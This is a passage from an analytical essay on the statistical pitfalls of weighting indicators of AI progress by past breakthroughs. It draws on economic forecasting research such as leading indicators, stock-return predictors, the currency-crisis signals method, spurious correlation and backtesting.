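One way to limit this freedom is to use a rule to decide what counts as a breakthrough. The most thorough attempt is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), which studies sudden jumps in technology. AI Impacts wanted to learn whether AI is likely to advance this way, so it drew most of its cases from other fields, such as bridges, explosives, ships and telegraph cables.

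The rule measures a jump in years of progress. For each new data point, the researchers take the gain since the last one, divide it by the past yearly rate of progress, and subtract the years that actually went by:

Jump = (new value − last value) / past yearly progress − years elapsed

In the study's example, a technology stood at 600 units five years ago, had been improving by two units a year, and now reaches 800. The 200-unit gain equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, so subtracting the five years that passed leaves a jump of 95 years. The study counts jumps of more than ten years as substantial and more than a hundred as large. It calls a jump robust if a researcher judges that the new point departs clearly from a well-established trend.

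AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found 88 substantial jumps from 63 separate events. Ten of those events produced a jump that was both large and robust. One was the development of nuclear weapons, which increased the energy released per weight of explosive by the equivalent of about 7,000 years of earlier progress.

The events often differ from those a historian would pick. Penicillin produced no ten-year jump in progress on reducing US deaths from syphilis. Rouen Cathedral counts as a jump of more than a century on one measure of height, even though a taller structure had already been built by 1876. A rule that ignores reputation should produce such differences, even if some of the results look odd.

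The rule's weakness is that it governs measurement but not the choice of cases. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* says the researchers collected about ninety suggestions from sources including Facebook, Quora, a bounty on their website and image searches for abrupt-looking graphs. They chose among these without a formal procedure, left out many for lack of data, and had around fifty still to finish. Because they were looking for jumps, they expect their sample to contain too many. They found a large, robust jump in 32% of their trends, which they treat as an upper bound at best. A comment on the LessWrong post *a prior for technological discontinuities* makes the same point by listing the stages of filtering a case had to pass to be counted in the 32%.

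Identifying past breakthroughs also requires a judgement about the shape of the earlier trend. The tonnage and displacement of the Royal Navy's largest warships show 17 substantial jumps between 1637 and 1876 if one assumes linear or exponential growth. None of the 17 remains if one assumes a hyperbolic curve, which steepens faster than an exponential.

Neither of the study's two AI series contains a ten-year jump, so an AI index that used this threshold would get no events from them. AlexNet falls short on every scale, and so does every yearly rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. A three-year threshold would include AlexNet, but a five-year threshold would include it on only one of the three scales. Choosing the threshold after seeing these results would amount to choosing events by hand.

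### What hindsight did to an economic index

Nobody has measured how much retrospective bias adds to the apparent value of AI indicators, but economists have spent decades studying an index similar to the proposed one. The US composite index of leading indicators combines monthly series such as building permits, new orders and share prices to give early warning of turns in the economy. Its compilers picked the components partly for their past performance. Zarnowitz (1992), in *Composite Indexes of Leading, Coincident, and Lagging Indicators*, describes a 1967 scoring scheme in which 40% of an indicator's score depended on how regularly it had moved with, or ahead of, past business cycles. The rest depended on its economic importance, measurement quality, smoothness and how promptly it was published.

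Earlier studies had usually tested the composite leading index on its final, corrected figures. In *Forecasting Output with the Composite Leading Index*, Diebold and Rudebusch (1991) used only the provisional figures that a forecaster would have had each month. The index had helped forecast industrial production with the corrected data, but it performed substantially worse with the provisional data and no longer helped. In many cases, a simple model using only past production did best.

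Corrections to the underlying statistics were only part of the difference. A companion chapter, *Turning point prediction with the composite leading index* (1991), explains that the compilers also updated the weights afterwards and added or dropped components to improve the index's lead. If a new component was added because it had fallen before the last recession, the recalculated index would show a warning that nobody had received at the time. To remove this hindsight, Diebold and Rudebusch assembled every estimate of the index since it began in 1968, a dataset of more than 70,000 entries.

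Later researchers dispute how much of the failure comes from changing the components. McGuckin and Ozyildirim (2003), in *Real-Time Tests of the Leading Economic Index*, argue that the compilers mostly replaced series because the data had deteriorated or better data had appeared. In their tests, the index improved real-time forecasts even with its changing components. They were not neutral, since they worked for the Conference Board, which by then published the index. But they concede that a 1996 revision removed two false alarms from the index's history, and that nobody can rule out selection bias.

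The index has also done better since. Heij, van Dijk and Groenen (2009), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Real-Time Data*, repeated the exercise for 1989 to 2009 and found that the index reduced the mean squared error of real-time forecasts of industrial production by 10–15%. It gave no such gain for the broader measure of current economic activity on which the Conference Board had reported success. Leading indicators can therefore have some value in real time, but Diebold and Rudebusch's objection to testing them on revised data still holds. Every method that Heij and colleagues tried looked considerably better with data that became available only later. The revisions could be large. For example, the growth rate of industrial production for the second half of 2007 went from 0.8% in the first release to 2.2% in the final one.

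An AI index would probably be more exposed to this problem than the US index, which had monthly data and an official chronology of recessions. The AI index would have only a handful of events that its maker chose, and half of its compute readings in the table above are reconstructions.

### How stock-market predictors faded

The stock market offers a cleaner measurement because researchers have published many predictors of returns, which can be tested on later prices. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) examined 97 company characteristics that published studies had linked to later stock returns. For most of them, they simulated buying the fifth of stocks with the highest predicted returns and betting against the fifth with the lowest. They compared the returns in three periods: the years covered by the original study, the gap between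 the end of those data and publication, and the years after publication.

In the original samples, the average strategy earned 0.582% a month. Returns were 26% lower between the end of the sample and publication, and 58% lower after publication. The 26% figure is more relevant here because it includes the effect of researchers finding patterns that were partly luck. McLean and Pontiff treat it as an upper limit on that effect, since some investors may have heard of a predictor before publication and traded its profits away. They attribute the further fall after publication, which is larger, to investors who read the research and acted on it.

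The 26% fall was not uniform. Predictors with the highest returns in the original sample lost the most, as one would expect if the best results owed the most to luck. Historical weighting gives the most weight to indicators with the strongest past results. In the made-up example, if A's correlation of 0.8 fell by 26% while those of B and C held, A's weight would drop from 0.53 to 0.46. If every correlation fell by the same proportion, the weights would not change.

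Even this measurement varied with the list of predictors. McLean and Pontiff's May 2013 draft had 82 predictors, and the fall before publication was about 10%, too small to distinguish from zero. The final version has 15 more predictors and a fall of 26%. McLean and Pontiff may have changed other things between the drafts, but such a large change is a reason not to treat 26% as a constant that applies to AI. If anything, 26% is likely to be too low for AI, because the original finance studies covered 27 years of data on average, and it is much easier to be lucky with six events.

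### Keeping hindsight out

The most important remedy is to set the rule for events before looking at any indicator. The rule has to cover how to measure cases and also which cases are eligible, which AI Impacts left open. It should also cover details such as whether o1 dates from its preview or its full release. The rule can still take reputation into account if every event gets the same amount of hindsight. For instance, an index maker could consider only what experts wrote within two years of an advance. The list might then miss an advance that was slow to gain recognition, like the transformer, and events from the last two years would have to wait, but AlexNet would no longer get credit for the decade that followed it.

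The record should include indicators that are no longer useful. The index's maker would draw up the list of candidates once, including ImageNet and chess ratings, and report how each did, whether or not it ends up in the index. If only two of 40 candidates are selected, readers need to know about all 40.

The index's maker can do as economists do and store each figure with two dates: the period it describes and the day it was first published. METR's time horizon for GPT-3 would then be a 2020 figure first published in 2025, so a test of the index as of 2021 would leave it out. The same rule has to apply to every series in the test. *Real‐time macroeconomic forecasting with leading indicators* (2011), the published version of the Heij study, warns that combining original data for a leading index with revised data for production obscures what the index can predict.

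Requiring early data often means accepting rough figures. Zarnowitz reports that the leading index's 12 components scored 79 out of 100 for timing, compared with 76 for the average leading series, but 65 for how little their figures needed revising, compared with 72. The index as a whole scored zero on revisions, mainly because some components arrived too late for its first release. An AI index that relied on companies' launch-day benchmark scores would face the same trade-off between speed and accuracy.

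The last remedy is to have people label the events without seeing the indicators. At least two labellers would work independently, using a description of each advance, and whoever compiles the record would publish how often they agreed. This stops anyone from adjusting the list to improve a correlation, but the labellers will still know some of the history. Anyone qualified to judge AI research will have heard that compute rose enormously before GPT-3. Asking them to judge each advance from documents of its own time would help, though a specialist will still recognise AlexNet from a one-line description.

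This record is much easier to compile for future breakthroughs than for past ones. An index maker could start now by storing every indicator as it comes out and setting the rule for what counts as a breakthrough before the next one happens. But at the pace of the six-event list, an archive begun in 2026 would not contain five breakthroughs until about 2038.

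## Turning the record into weights, and what a small sample can support

An index maker who has compiled the record as carefully as possible can turn it into weights in three established ways. The first uses the correlations directly, and the second uses regression coefficients. The third is the signals method, which economists devised to predict currency crises, and it counts how often each indicator gave a timely warning. All three will produce weights from only five or six breakthroughs, and the output will look normal.

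### Weights proportional to correlation

In the made-up example, dividing the correlations of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 by their total gave A, B and C weights of 0.53, 0.33 and 0.13. This formula leaves several decisions to the maker. A negative correlation would give a negative weight, so the maker has to drop that indicator or reverse its scale. Breakthroughs may follow an indicator by a year or two, so the maker also has to pick a lag, and trying several makes a high correlation by chance more likely. The maker could just as well make the weights proportional to the square of each correlation, which is the share of the variation in one series that a straight-line relation with the other accounts for. The squares are 0.64, 0.25 and 0.04, so A's weight would rise to 0.69 and the index would go from 67 to 76, with no change in the data.

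The method also doesn't account for overlap between indicators. If the maker adds a near-copy of A, such as a second estimate of training compute, its correlation will also be about 0.8. Together, A and the near-copy will get 1.6 / 2.3, or about 70%, of the weight, up from 53% for A alone.

### Regression coefficients

Regression deals with the copying problem because it judges the indicators together, an advantage that the IMF's *Leading Indicators of Currency and Banking Crises* points out. The index maker assumes that

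y = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ + error

where y is the number of breakthroughs in a period and the x's are the growth of the indicators. A computer finds the values of b that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. If the indicators are all on the same scale, the maker can rescale b₁ to bₙ so that they sum to 1 and use them as weights. When each period either has a breakthrough or doesn't, a probit model suits the data better. It feeds the weighted sum through an S-shaped curve, which turns it into a probability between 0 and 1.

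With two indicators, the arithmetic fits on one line. If every series has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, A's coefficient is

b_A = (r_A − r_AB × r_B) / (1 − r_AB²)

where r_A and r_B are the correlations with breakthroughs and r_AB is the correlation between the two indicators. B's coefficient is the same with the letters swapped. If r_AB is 0.5, A gets 0.73 and B gets 0.13. If r_AB is 0.7, A gets 0.88 and B gets −0.12, so the index would fall whenever B rose, even though B rose along with past breakthroughs. The algebra is right, because once A is in the equation B adds almost nothing, and the little it adds happens to point down. But few people would trust an index that drops when a benchmark score improves. And with eight observations, a measured r_AB of 0.7 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0 to 0.94, so the data can't settle whether B's weight should be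 positive or negative.

Every estimated coefficient also leaves less data for judging the fit. Three indicators and the constant b₀ require four coefficients, so eight observations leave only four degrees of freedom. Seven indicators and a constant would fit the eight observations perfectly, even if the indicators were random numbers. Equal weights avoid this problem because they aren't estimated from the data, and fitted weights need a good deal of data to outperform them.

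### Counting warnings instead

*Leading Indicators of Currency Crises* (Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart, 1998) proposed the signals method. The method is a natural model for an AI index because it targets rare events with dates, like breakthroughs, rather than a smooth series like output. *Currency and Banking Crises* (Kaminsky, 2000) describes the data, which cover 76 currency crises in 20 countries between 1970 and 1995.

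Berg and Pattillo (1999) describe the method in detail in *Are Currency Crises Predictable?*. A month counts as a crisis when a weighted average of that month's falls in the exchange rate and in foreign reserves is more than three standard deviations above its mean. Kaminsky and her colleagues chose 15 candidate indicators, such as exports, share prices and bank deposits, based on economic theory and the monthly data available.

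Each indicator gets a threshold, which is a percentile of its own history in each country. If the threshold for the growth of domestic credit is the 80th percentile, the indicator signals in any month when credit growth is in the top 20% for that country. The method then looks at whether a crisis followed within 24 months and puts each month in one of four cells:

| | Crisis within 24 months | No crisis within 24 months |
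|---|---|---|
| Signal | H (hits) | F (false alarms) |
| No signal | M (misses) | Q (quiet months) |

The noise-to-signal ratio compares the two columns:

Noise-to-signal ratio = [F / (F + Q)] / [H / (H + M)]

The numerator is the share of calm months in which the indicator gave a false alarm, and the denominator is the share of pre-crisis months in which it gave a warning. Using shares instead of raw counts adjusts for calm months being more common. In Kaminsky's data, only 29% of months fell in the two years before a currency crisis, so an indicator that signalled at random would produce more false alarms than correct warnings.

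For each indicator, the economists tried a range of percentiles and kept the one with the lowest ratio, using the same percentile in every country. Kaminsky drops any indicator with a ratio of 1 or more, because it is no better than noise, and weights each of the others by the inverse of its ratio. The composite index for a month is the sum of the weights of the indicators that are signalling. In the original estimates, the real exchange rate (the exchange rate adjusted for inflation) had the lowest ratio, 0.19, which gives it a weight of 5.3. Growth in imports had a ratio of 1.16 and would get no weight.

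The 24-month window wouldn't work for an AI index because almost any signal would look accurate. The six breakthroughs listed in the previous section came 2.4 years apart on average, so if they had been evenly spaced, about five-sixths of the months between them would have fallen in the two years before the next breakthrough. A shorter window solves that problem but requires indicators with more precise timing.

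### What the weight means

Turned upside down, the noise-to-signal ratio becomes a quantity with a long history in statistics:

1 / ratio = [H / (H + M)] / [F / (F + Q)] = P(signal | event follows) / P(signal | no event follows)

This is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often a signal appears before an event than at other times. Bayes' rule shows how to use it:

Odds after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio

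An invented record covers 20 half-years, 5 of which preceded a breakthrough. The signal appeared in 4 of those 5 and in 2 of the other 15.

| | Breakthrough follows | None follows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| No signal | 1 | 13 | 14 |
| Total | 5 | 15 | 20 |

The indicator's weight is its likelihood ratio, which is the hit rate (4/5) divided by the false-alarm rate (2/15), or 6. Before a signal, the odds of a breakthrough are 5 to 15, or 1 to 3. A signal multiplies those odds by 6, making them 2 to 1, a 67% chance. Counting gives the same answer, since a breakthrough followed 4 of the 6 signals.

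Figures on currency crises fit the same rule. *Early Warning System* (Reinhart, Goldstein and Kaminsky, 2000) reports a ratio of 0.22 for the real exchange rate, the inverse of a likelihood ratio of about 4.5. The base rate was about 27%, so Bayes' rule gives a 63% chance of a crisis after a signal. The book reports 62.1%, and the difference is due to rounding.

So a weight from the signals method has a meaning, whereas A's weight of 0.53 is only the ratio of 0.8 to 1.5. Kaminsky's composite index loses that meaning because it adds the weights. If a second indicator with a likelihood ratio of 4 also signals, the index rises to 10. If the two indicators' errors are independent, Bayes' rule multiplies the ratios to get 24, and the chance of a breakthrough rises to 89%. The index also adds nothing when an indicator doesn't signal. In the invented record, the absence of a signal has a likelihood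 ratio of (1/5) / (13/15), or 0.23, and lowers the chance of a breakthrough from 25% to 7%.

Kaminsky avoids this problem by dividing the index's values into ranges and counting how often a crisis followed when the index was in each range, instead of reading the sum as a probability. That is reasonable with 76 crises and about 6,000 country-months of data, but with five breakthroughs, most ranges would contain one breakthrough or none.

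### Moving one event

Suppose a second person goes through the same invented record and decides that one of the four breakthroughs with a signal was only an ordinary advance. People disagree in this way about ChatGPT. The signal now precedes 3 of 4 breakthroughs and appears in 3 of the other 16 periods. This one judgement cuts the weight by a third, to a likelihood ratio of (3/4) / (3/16) = 4, although the indicator's readings are the same. The chance of a breakthrough after a signal is now 50%.

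Something similar happened to the original currency study, despite its 76 events and its formula for identifying them. Berg and Pattillo tried to reproduce it with the same 20 countries and years. Their version of the formula failed to match 14 of the 76 crisis dates. They also used data that statistical agencies had since revised, and cleaned it themselves. Only 8 of the 12 indicators that Kaminsky and her colleagues found useful remained useful in the rerun. The table shows some of the results, with the weight that each ratio implies.

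| Indicator | Original ratio | Original weight | Rerun ratio | Rerun weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real exchange rate | 0.19 | 5.3 | 0.24 | 4.2 |
| Exports | 0.42 | 2.4 | 0.49 | 2.0 |
| Share prices | 0.47 | 2.1 | 1.81 | Dropped |
| Money supply relative to reserves | 0.48 | 2.1 | 0.46 | 2.2 |
| Industrial production | 0.52 | 1.9 | 1.23 | Dropped |
| Terms of trade | 0.77 | 1.3 | 1.42 | Dropped |
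| Imports | 1.16 | Dropped | 1.19 | Dropped |

Share prices went from the third-best indicator to one of the worst. Berg and Pattillo don't separate the effect of the crisis dates from that of the data, but they note that seemingly small revisions could strongly influence the results.

Reinhart and colleagues found more stable rankings. They added five countries, for a total of 87 currency crises, and by their count no indicator moved more than one place. Share prices came second with a ratio of 0.46. But 20 of the 25 countries were also in the original study, and two of the three researchers had worked on it. It seems that the weights stayed stable when the same people extended their own record, but some fell sharply when other people rebuilt it. Rebuilding is the greater risk for an AI index, because there is no agreed formula for defining a breakthrough and anyone building a rival index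 would probably start with a different list.

### How much five events can tell

Even if everyone agreed on the list, five breakthroughs would say little about how often the signal really precedes one. The usual way to express this is a 95% confidence interval, a range from a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. For 4 hits in 5, the lower end is the hit rate p at which four or more hits would have only a 2.5% chance:

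5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵ = 0.025, so p = 0.28

The upper end is the rate at which four or fewer hits would have a 2.5% chance, so p⁵ = 0.975 and p is about 0.99. The true hit rate could therefore be anywhere from about 28% to 99%. The false-alarm rate, estimated from 2 in 15, has an interval of about 2% to 40%.

The likelihood ratio combines both uncertainties. A standard approximation, which is rough for numbers this small, gives the logarithm of the ratio a standard error of

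√(1/4 − 1/5 + 1/2 − 1/15) = 0.70

and a 95% interval for the ratio of about 1.5 to 23. At 1.5, a signal would raise the chance of a breakthrough from 25% to 34%, and at 23 it would raise it to 89%. An index maker would care very much which of these was true, and the record can't tell them apart.

Splitting the record into shorter periods does not increase the number of breakthroughs in it. If the maker used monthly readings and a 24-month window, five breakthroughs that were far enough apart would supply 120 pre-breakthrough months. If the signal was on in 96 of them, the hit rate would still be 80%, but the textbook interval would shrink to 73% to 87%. That interval is too narrow because it treats the months as independent, and a signal that is on in March will usually be on in April too.

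In a small sample, the noise-to-signal ratio can also give too much weight to an indicator that rarely signals. Suppose an indicator signalled only once in the 20 half-years and a breakthrough happened to follow. It missed four breakthroughs out of five, but it had no false alarms, so its ratio is 0 and its weight is infinite. Statisticians often deal with empty cells by adding 0.5 to every cell. Even with that correction, the indicator that signalled once gets a weight of 8, while the one that caught four breakthroughs out of five gets 4.8. Since the method picks the threshold with the lowest ratio, it will tend to choose thresholds so strict that an indicator almost never signals. The best currency indicator, the real exchange rate, is somewhat like this. Kaminsky calls it very conservative, and Reinhart and colleagues find that it signalled 58% of crises, against 80% for exports.

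### Whether 0.8 is really more than 0.2

Correlations are just as uncertain. The statistician Ronald Fisher found a transformation that makes the uncertainty easy to calculate:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)], with standard error 1 / √(n − 3)

where n is the number of observations. Suppose the correlations in the made-up example came from eight yearly observations. For A, r = 0.8 gives z = 1.10. The standard error is 1 / √5, or 0.447, and 1.96 standard errors are 0.88, so the interval for z runs from 0.22 to 1.98. Converting both ends back with r = (e²ᶻ − 1) / (e²ᶻ + 1) gives 0.22 to 0.96.

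| Indicator | Correlation | z | 95% interval for the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 1.10 | 0.22 to 0.96 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.55 | −0.32 to 0.89 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.20 | −0.59 to 0.79 |

All three intervals contain 0.5, so the record is compatible with the three indicators being equally good. If they are, each should have a weight of one third, and the index should be 53 rather than 67.

Two correlations can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap, so it is worth testing the difference directly. A and C are 0.90 apart on the z scale. If the two estimates were independent, the standard error of that difference would be √(2/5), or 0.63, so the gap is about 1.4 standard errors, short of the 1.96 needed for significance at the usual 5% level. They are not quite independent, since both use the same breakthroughs, and the exact figure depends on how A and C move together. So even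 the order of the three is not established. By the same rough calculation, it would take about 13 yearly observations to separate 0.8 from 0.2, 29 to separate 0.8 from 0.5, and 67 to separate 0.5 from 0.2, which would mean starting the record when there was hardly any AI to measure.

Fisher's calculation assumes that the eight pairs of numbers are independent draws from a single two-dimensional bell curve. An AI record violates every part of this assumption. Yearly counts of breakthroughs are mostly zeros and ones, so they don't follow a bell curve. An indicator that grew fast last year will often grow fast this year, so the draws aren't independent. And the industry changed so much between AlexNet in 2012 and o1 in 2024 that the draws don't come from a single distribution. Dependence from year to year usually makes the real uncertainty larger than the formula gives, so these intervals are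 more likely to be too narrow than too wide.

A's interval at least excludes zero. If the maker had chosen A before seeing any data, the correlation would be some evidence that A moves with breakthroughs, but few index makers will be able to claim they chose their indicators that way.

### The cost of searching

For the 40 irrelevant indicators in the previous section's example, the chance that at least one passes the 5% test by luck is

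1 − 0.95⁴⁰ = 0.87

if the indicators are independent. Someone who searches through 40 useless indicators will thus find a "significant" one 87% of the time.

The 87% is the same for any number of observations, but a lucky indicator looks more impressive when there are few. With 100 observations, a correlation passes the test at about 0.20, which most people would consider weak. With eight, it has to reach 0.71. Any indicator that passes by luck will therefore have a correlation of at least 0.71 in either direction, and historical weighting gives a high weight to a high positive correlation. If all 40 indicators were pure noise, there would still be about a 50% chance that at least one reached 0.8 or −0.8, which is as strong as A's correlation.

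The simplest correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, divides the 5% threshold by the number of indicators tried. For 40 indicators, the threshold becomes 0.125%, and with eight observations a correlation would have to exceed about 0.92 to pass. Indicator A would fail. With so few observations, the correction might also reject an indicator that really does move with breakthroughs.

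Real indicators are not independent. Training compute, chip sales and investment rise together, so 40 indicators may amount to ten or fifteen separate tries, which would lower the 87%. But when one indicator in a related group passes by luck, the others tend to pass too, and the maker may mistake this for confirmation.

The count should also include unreported searches, such as those over different lags, thresholds and lists of breakthroughs. Berg and Pattillo consider this danger "acute" in research on currency crises, where there are few crises and many possible predictors. Kaminsky and her colleagues started from 15 indicators, each with a theoretical reason behind it. An index maker who did the same for AI would be much more credible than one who started from every available dataset.

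### Two lines that both go up

The errors discussed so far come from small samples, and a longer record would reduce them. Trends cause a different problem, which a longer record may not fix. Nearly everything in AI has gone up for a decade, and any two rising series will correlate.

The statistician Udny Yule explained this in *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?* (1926). He compared the share of English marriages that took place in the Church of England with the English death rate from 1866 to 1911. Both fell over those 46 years, and their correlation was 0.95. The standard test put the odds against such a result arising by chance at many millions to one. Yule noted that someone might credit both declines to the progress of science, but he dismissed the correlation as a fluke. The test failed because it assumes that each year's figure is independent of the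 others, which is not true of a series that falls steadily for decades.

Yule showed how badly this can mislead with two smooth waves of the same length, one a quarter of a cycle behind the other. Over a full cycle their correlation is zero. But over a short stretch both waves are nearly straight lines, so they correlate at almost exactly 1 or −1. He worked out the correlations for stretches of different lengths placed at random. When the stretch was shorter than the full cycle, the most common results were the ones furthest from the true value of zero. The twelve-year record of deep learning may well be a similarly short stretch of a longer pattern.

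Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, simulated 100 pairs of unrelated random walks, each 50 steps long. In a random walk, each value is the last value plus a random step. The standard 5% test should have found a relationship in about 5 of the pairs, but it found one in 76. Adding more unrelated series to the regression raised the rate of false findings, which reached 96% with five series. An index maker who puts five rising indicators into a regression should therefore expect a good fit whether or not any of them matters.

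A longer record doesn't make a correlation more reliable if the series behave like random walks. Johansen (2007), in *Correlation, regression, and cointegration of nonstationary economic time series*, credits Phillips (1986) with working out the theory behind the simulations. Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks*, report that the variance of the correlation between two independent random walks settles at about 0.241 as the walks get longer, a standard deviation of 0.49. Correlations of 0.5 in either direction are therefore routine between unrelated series of this kind.

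Some analysts switch to rank correlations, which use only the order of the values and so limit the influence of extreme ones. Xie and Zhu show that this doesn't solve the problem. For unrelated random walks, Spearman's rank correlation has a variance of 0.222, hardly better than ordinary correlation. Kendall's has a variance of 0.108, but the standard tests for both will almost always indicate a relationship if the series are long enough.

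### What differencing fixes and what it discards

The standard remedy is differencing, which means correlating the changes from one period to the next instead of the levels. Here is an invented indicator next to a running total of AI advances, over six years:

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | 10 | 14 | 17 | 22 | 25 | 31 |
| Change in indicator | | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
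| Advances to date | 3 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 19 | 22 |
| New advances | | 5 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 3 |

The levels correlate at 0.98, but the changes correlate at −0.56, so the indicator tended to grow more in the years with fewer advances. With only five changes, the interval runs from −0.97 to 0.64, which is too wide to conclude that the indicator holds AI back. The 0.98 isn't evidence in the indicator's favor either, because it comes almost entirely from both series going up. A running total can only go up, so it will correlate with almost anything that grows. The simplest version of historical weighting already avoids the worst of this problem, because it compares the number of breakthroughs in each year with the indicator's growth that year.

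In Granger and Newbold's simulations, differencing the data, which means using changes instead of levels, reduced how often the test found a relationship between unrelated random walks from 76% of cases to 8%. They also cite a 1971 study of British consumer spending between 1947 and 1962, in which other spending and the money supply seemed to explain 99% of the variation in levels but explained none of it in changes. But in simulations where each series was a random walk with added noise, the test on changes still gave false positives about twice as often as it should. AI indicators are probably like this, since benchmark scores contain a good deal of noise.

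Differencing also removes the shared upward trend. If more compute does produce more capable systems over the long run, that trend is the main evidence for it. Econometricians call two wandering series cointegrated if some combination of them stays stable, so that they never drift far apart. Tests for this need far more than six or eight observations. Differencing also magnifies measurement error, because each change contains the errors of two readings. It is sensitive to timing as well. If compute jumps in 2019 and the breakthrough comes in 2020, the changes for the same year won't match, and the maker will have to look for a lag.

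Granger and Newbold recommend estimating relationships in both levels and changes and interpreting the results together. For an AI index, that means publishing two correlations for every indicator. If an indicator correlates with breakthroughs in both levels and changes, that at least rules out trends as the only explanation. If the correlation appears only in levels, the indicator may still drive progress, but the case for weighting it has to come from knowledge of how AI systems work, because the historical record would look much the same if the indicator and progress were unrelated.

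## Testing the weights on events that did not shape them

An index maker who publishes correlations in both levels and changes is still judging the weights by the events used to set them. In an out-of-sample test, the maker sets the weights using some events and scores them on others. Economists and technology forecasters have run such tests for decades, with mixed results. AI has had too few breakthroughs for an index maker to apply the method at full scale.

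### Replaying the past

The usual test puts the index maker back at an earlier date and moves forward:

1. Pick a date, such as the end of 2017, and set aside everything published later, including later corrections to earlier figures.
2. Choose the indicators, the list of breakthroughs, the lag and the weights from what is left.
3. Write down a forecast for the next period, such as the probability of a breakthrough in the next half-year.
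4. Compare it with what happened and record the error.
5. Move the date forward, add the new data, set the weights again and repeat.

Forecasters call this backtesting or hindcasting. The hard part is choosing both the indicators and the weights without using later knowledge. In 2017 that would have meant considering chess ratings and ImageNet, and perhaps leaving out the transformer. Using a language model to choose doesn't help if its training data includes the years it is supposed to forecast. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) describes one way to avoid this, which is to limit AI forecasters to material published before each question's date. Its method can also generate new questions that are later than the models' training data.

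Forecasters often score probabilities with the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The score means little without a comparison, and there are two obvious alternatives to compare historical weights with.

The first is a plain trend. The six breakthroughs listed earlier came 2.4 years apart on average, or about 0.21 breakthroughs per half-year. Someone who ignores every indicator and gives a 21% chance of a breakthrough each half-year will score about 0.165 for as long as that rate holds. An index that scores 0.20 predicts less accurately than this constant forecast.

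The second baseline is an index with the same indicators and equal weights. If the historically weighted index beats the trend but not the equally weighted index, the indicators are useful but the historical weights add nothing. Someone who compares the index only with the trend could easily attribute to the weights an improvement that came from the indicators.

The index's maker also has to wait to find out whether forecasts were right. Berg and Pattillo wanted to know what a model of currency crises would have predicted in April 1997, just before the Asian crisis. Because the model predicts crises within 24 months, warnings issued after April 1995 could not yet be fully checked, so Berg and Pattillo set the thresholds on data that ended in that month. An AI index with a one-year window would lose its most recent year of data in the same way.

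If the maker needs three of the six breakthroughs to set the first weights, only GPT-3, ChatGPT and o1 remain to test them.

### Why leaving out one event is a weaker test

A maker with so few events may prefer to leave out one at a time, set the weights using the rest, and check whether those weights predict the omitted event. Six events then give six tests instead of three. But the maker usually chose the indicators after looking at all six, so the omitted event still influenced which indicators were used.

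Suppose 40 indicators are worthless, so that each has a 50% chance of making the right call on any breakthrough. The chance that at least one of them gets five out of five is

1 − (31/32)⁴⁰ = 0.72

A maker who searches all 40 will probably find such an indicator and give it most of the weight. Leaving out any one breakthrough doesn't change this, because the indicator was right about the other four. It was also right about the one left out, so it passes all five tests, but its chance of being right about the next breakthrough is still 50%.

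The maker can improve the test by repeating the whole search for indicators each time, without looking at the event left out. A worthless indicator that was right about four breakthroughs would then fail on the fifth half the time. But nobody can repeat the searches that the rest of the field has done. Training compute is a common candidate indicator today partly because of GPT-3, so leaving GPT-3 out of the test doesn't remove its influence.

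The economists Jeffrey Sachs, Aaron Tornell and Andrés Velasco built a model of which countries suffered most in the months after the Mexican crisis of December 1994. The model had seven coefficients fitted to 20 countries, and it explained 69% of the variation in how badly they were hit. When Berg and Pattillo applied it to the Asian crisis of 1997, the best version they tried explained only 5% of the variation in the ranking of countries.

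Tornell then published a slightly different version in 1998. It predicted the pattern of 1997 well when fitted to the Mexican crisis alone, but this was not a fully independent test because Tornell had designed it with both crises in view. Berg and Pattillo cite a later study that found it performed poorly on the crises of 1998. They conclude that a model should be tested on events that happened after it was designed. For an AI index, only breakthroughs that come after its publication fully meet that standard.

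### Warnings of currency crises

The economists who developed the signals method published before the Asian crisis, so the crisis was a fair test of their model. Berg and Pattillo used the model to estimate the risk of a crisis in each of 23 countries, month by month, and counted any estimate above 25% as an alarm.

| | Crisis within 24 months | No crisis within 24 months | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
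| Alarm | 31 | 52 | 83 |
| No alarm | 91 | 286 | 377 |
| Total | 122 | 338 | 460 |

The model gave an alarm in only 25% of the months that preceded a crisis. A crisis followed 37% of its alarms, compared with 24% of months without an alarm. Berg and Pattillo's test rejects the hypothesis that the alarms were no better than guesses, although consecutive months in one country are far from independent. The likelihood ratio is (31/122) / (52/338), or about 1.65, so an alarm would raise the chance of a crisis from 27% to 37%. That is informative but gives little basis for action.

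The model did somewhat better at ranking countries by how badly they would fare in 1997, explaining 28% of the variation. But it did not identify where the crisis would start. Throughout 1996, it put the risk of a crisis below 17% for Thailand and Indonesia, two of the worst-hit countries, and above 30% for Brazil and the Philippines, neither of which had a crisis by the model's definition at the time.

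The other two models in the comparison, including Sachs, Tornell and Velasco's, did no better than guesswork. Berg and Pattillo suggest that fitting an elaborate model closely to a few crises is an unpromising way to predict the next ones. The signals model drew on dozens of crises and was the only one of the three designed for forecasting. An AI index fitted to five or six breakthroughs would be much more like Sachs, Tornell and Velasco's model than the signals model.

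The signals model also improved when Berg and Pattillo added two indicators that economists already considered important before 1997: the current account balance and the level of the money supply relative to reserves. The share of pre-crisis months with an alarm rose from 25% to 32%, and false alarms fell from 63% to 60%. This isn't a clean test, because they knew what had happened in 1997 when they added the indicators. But the gain came from using economic reasoning to choose indicators, not from a better formula for weighting them.

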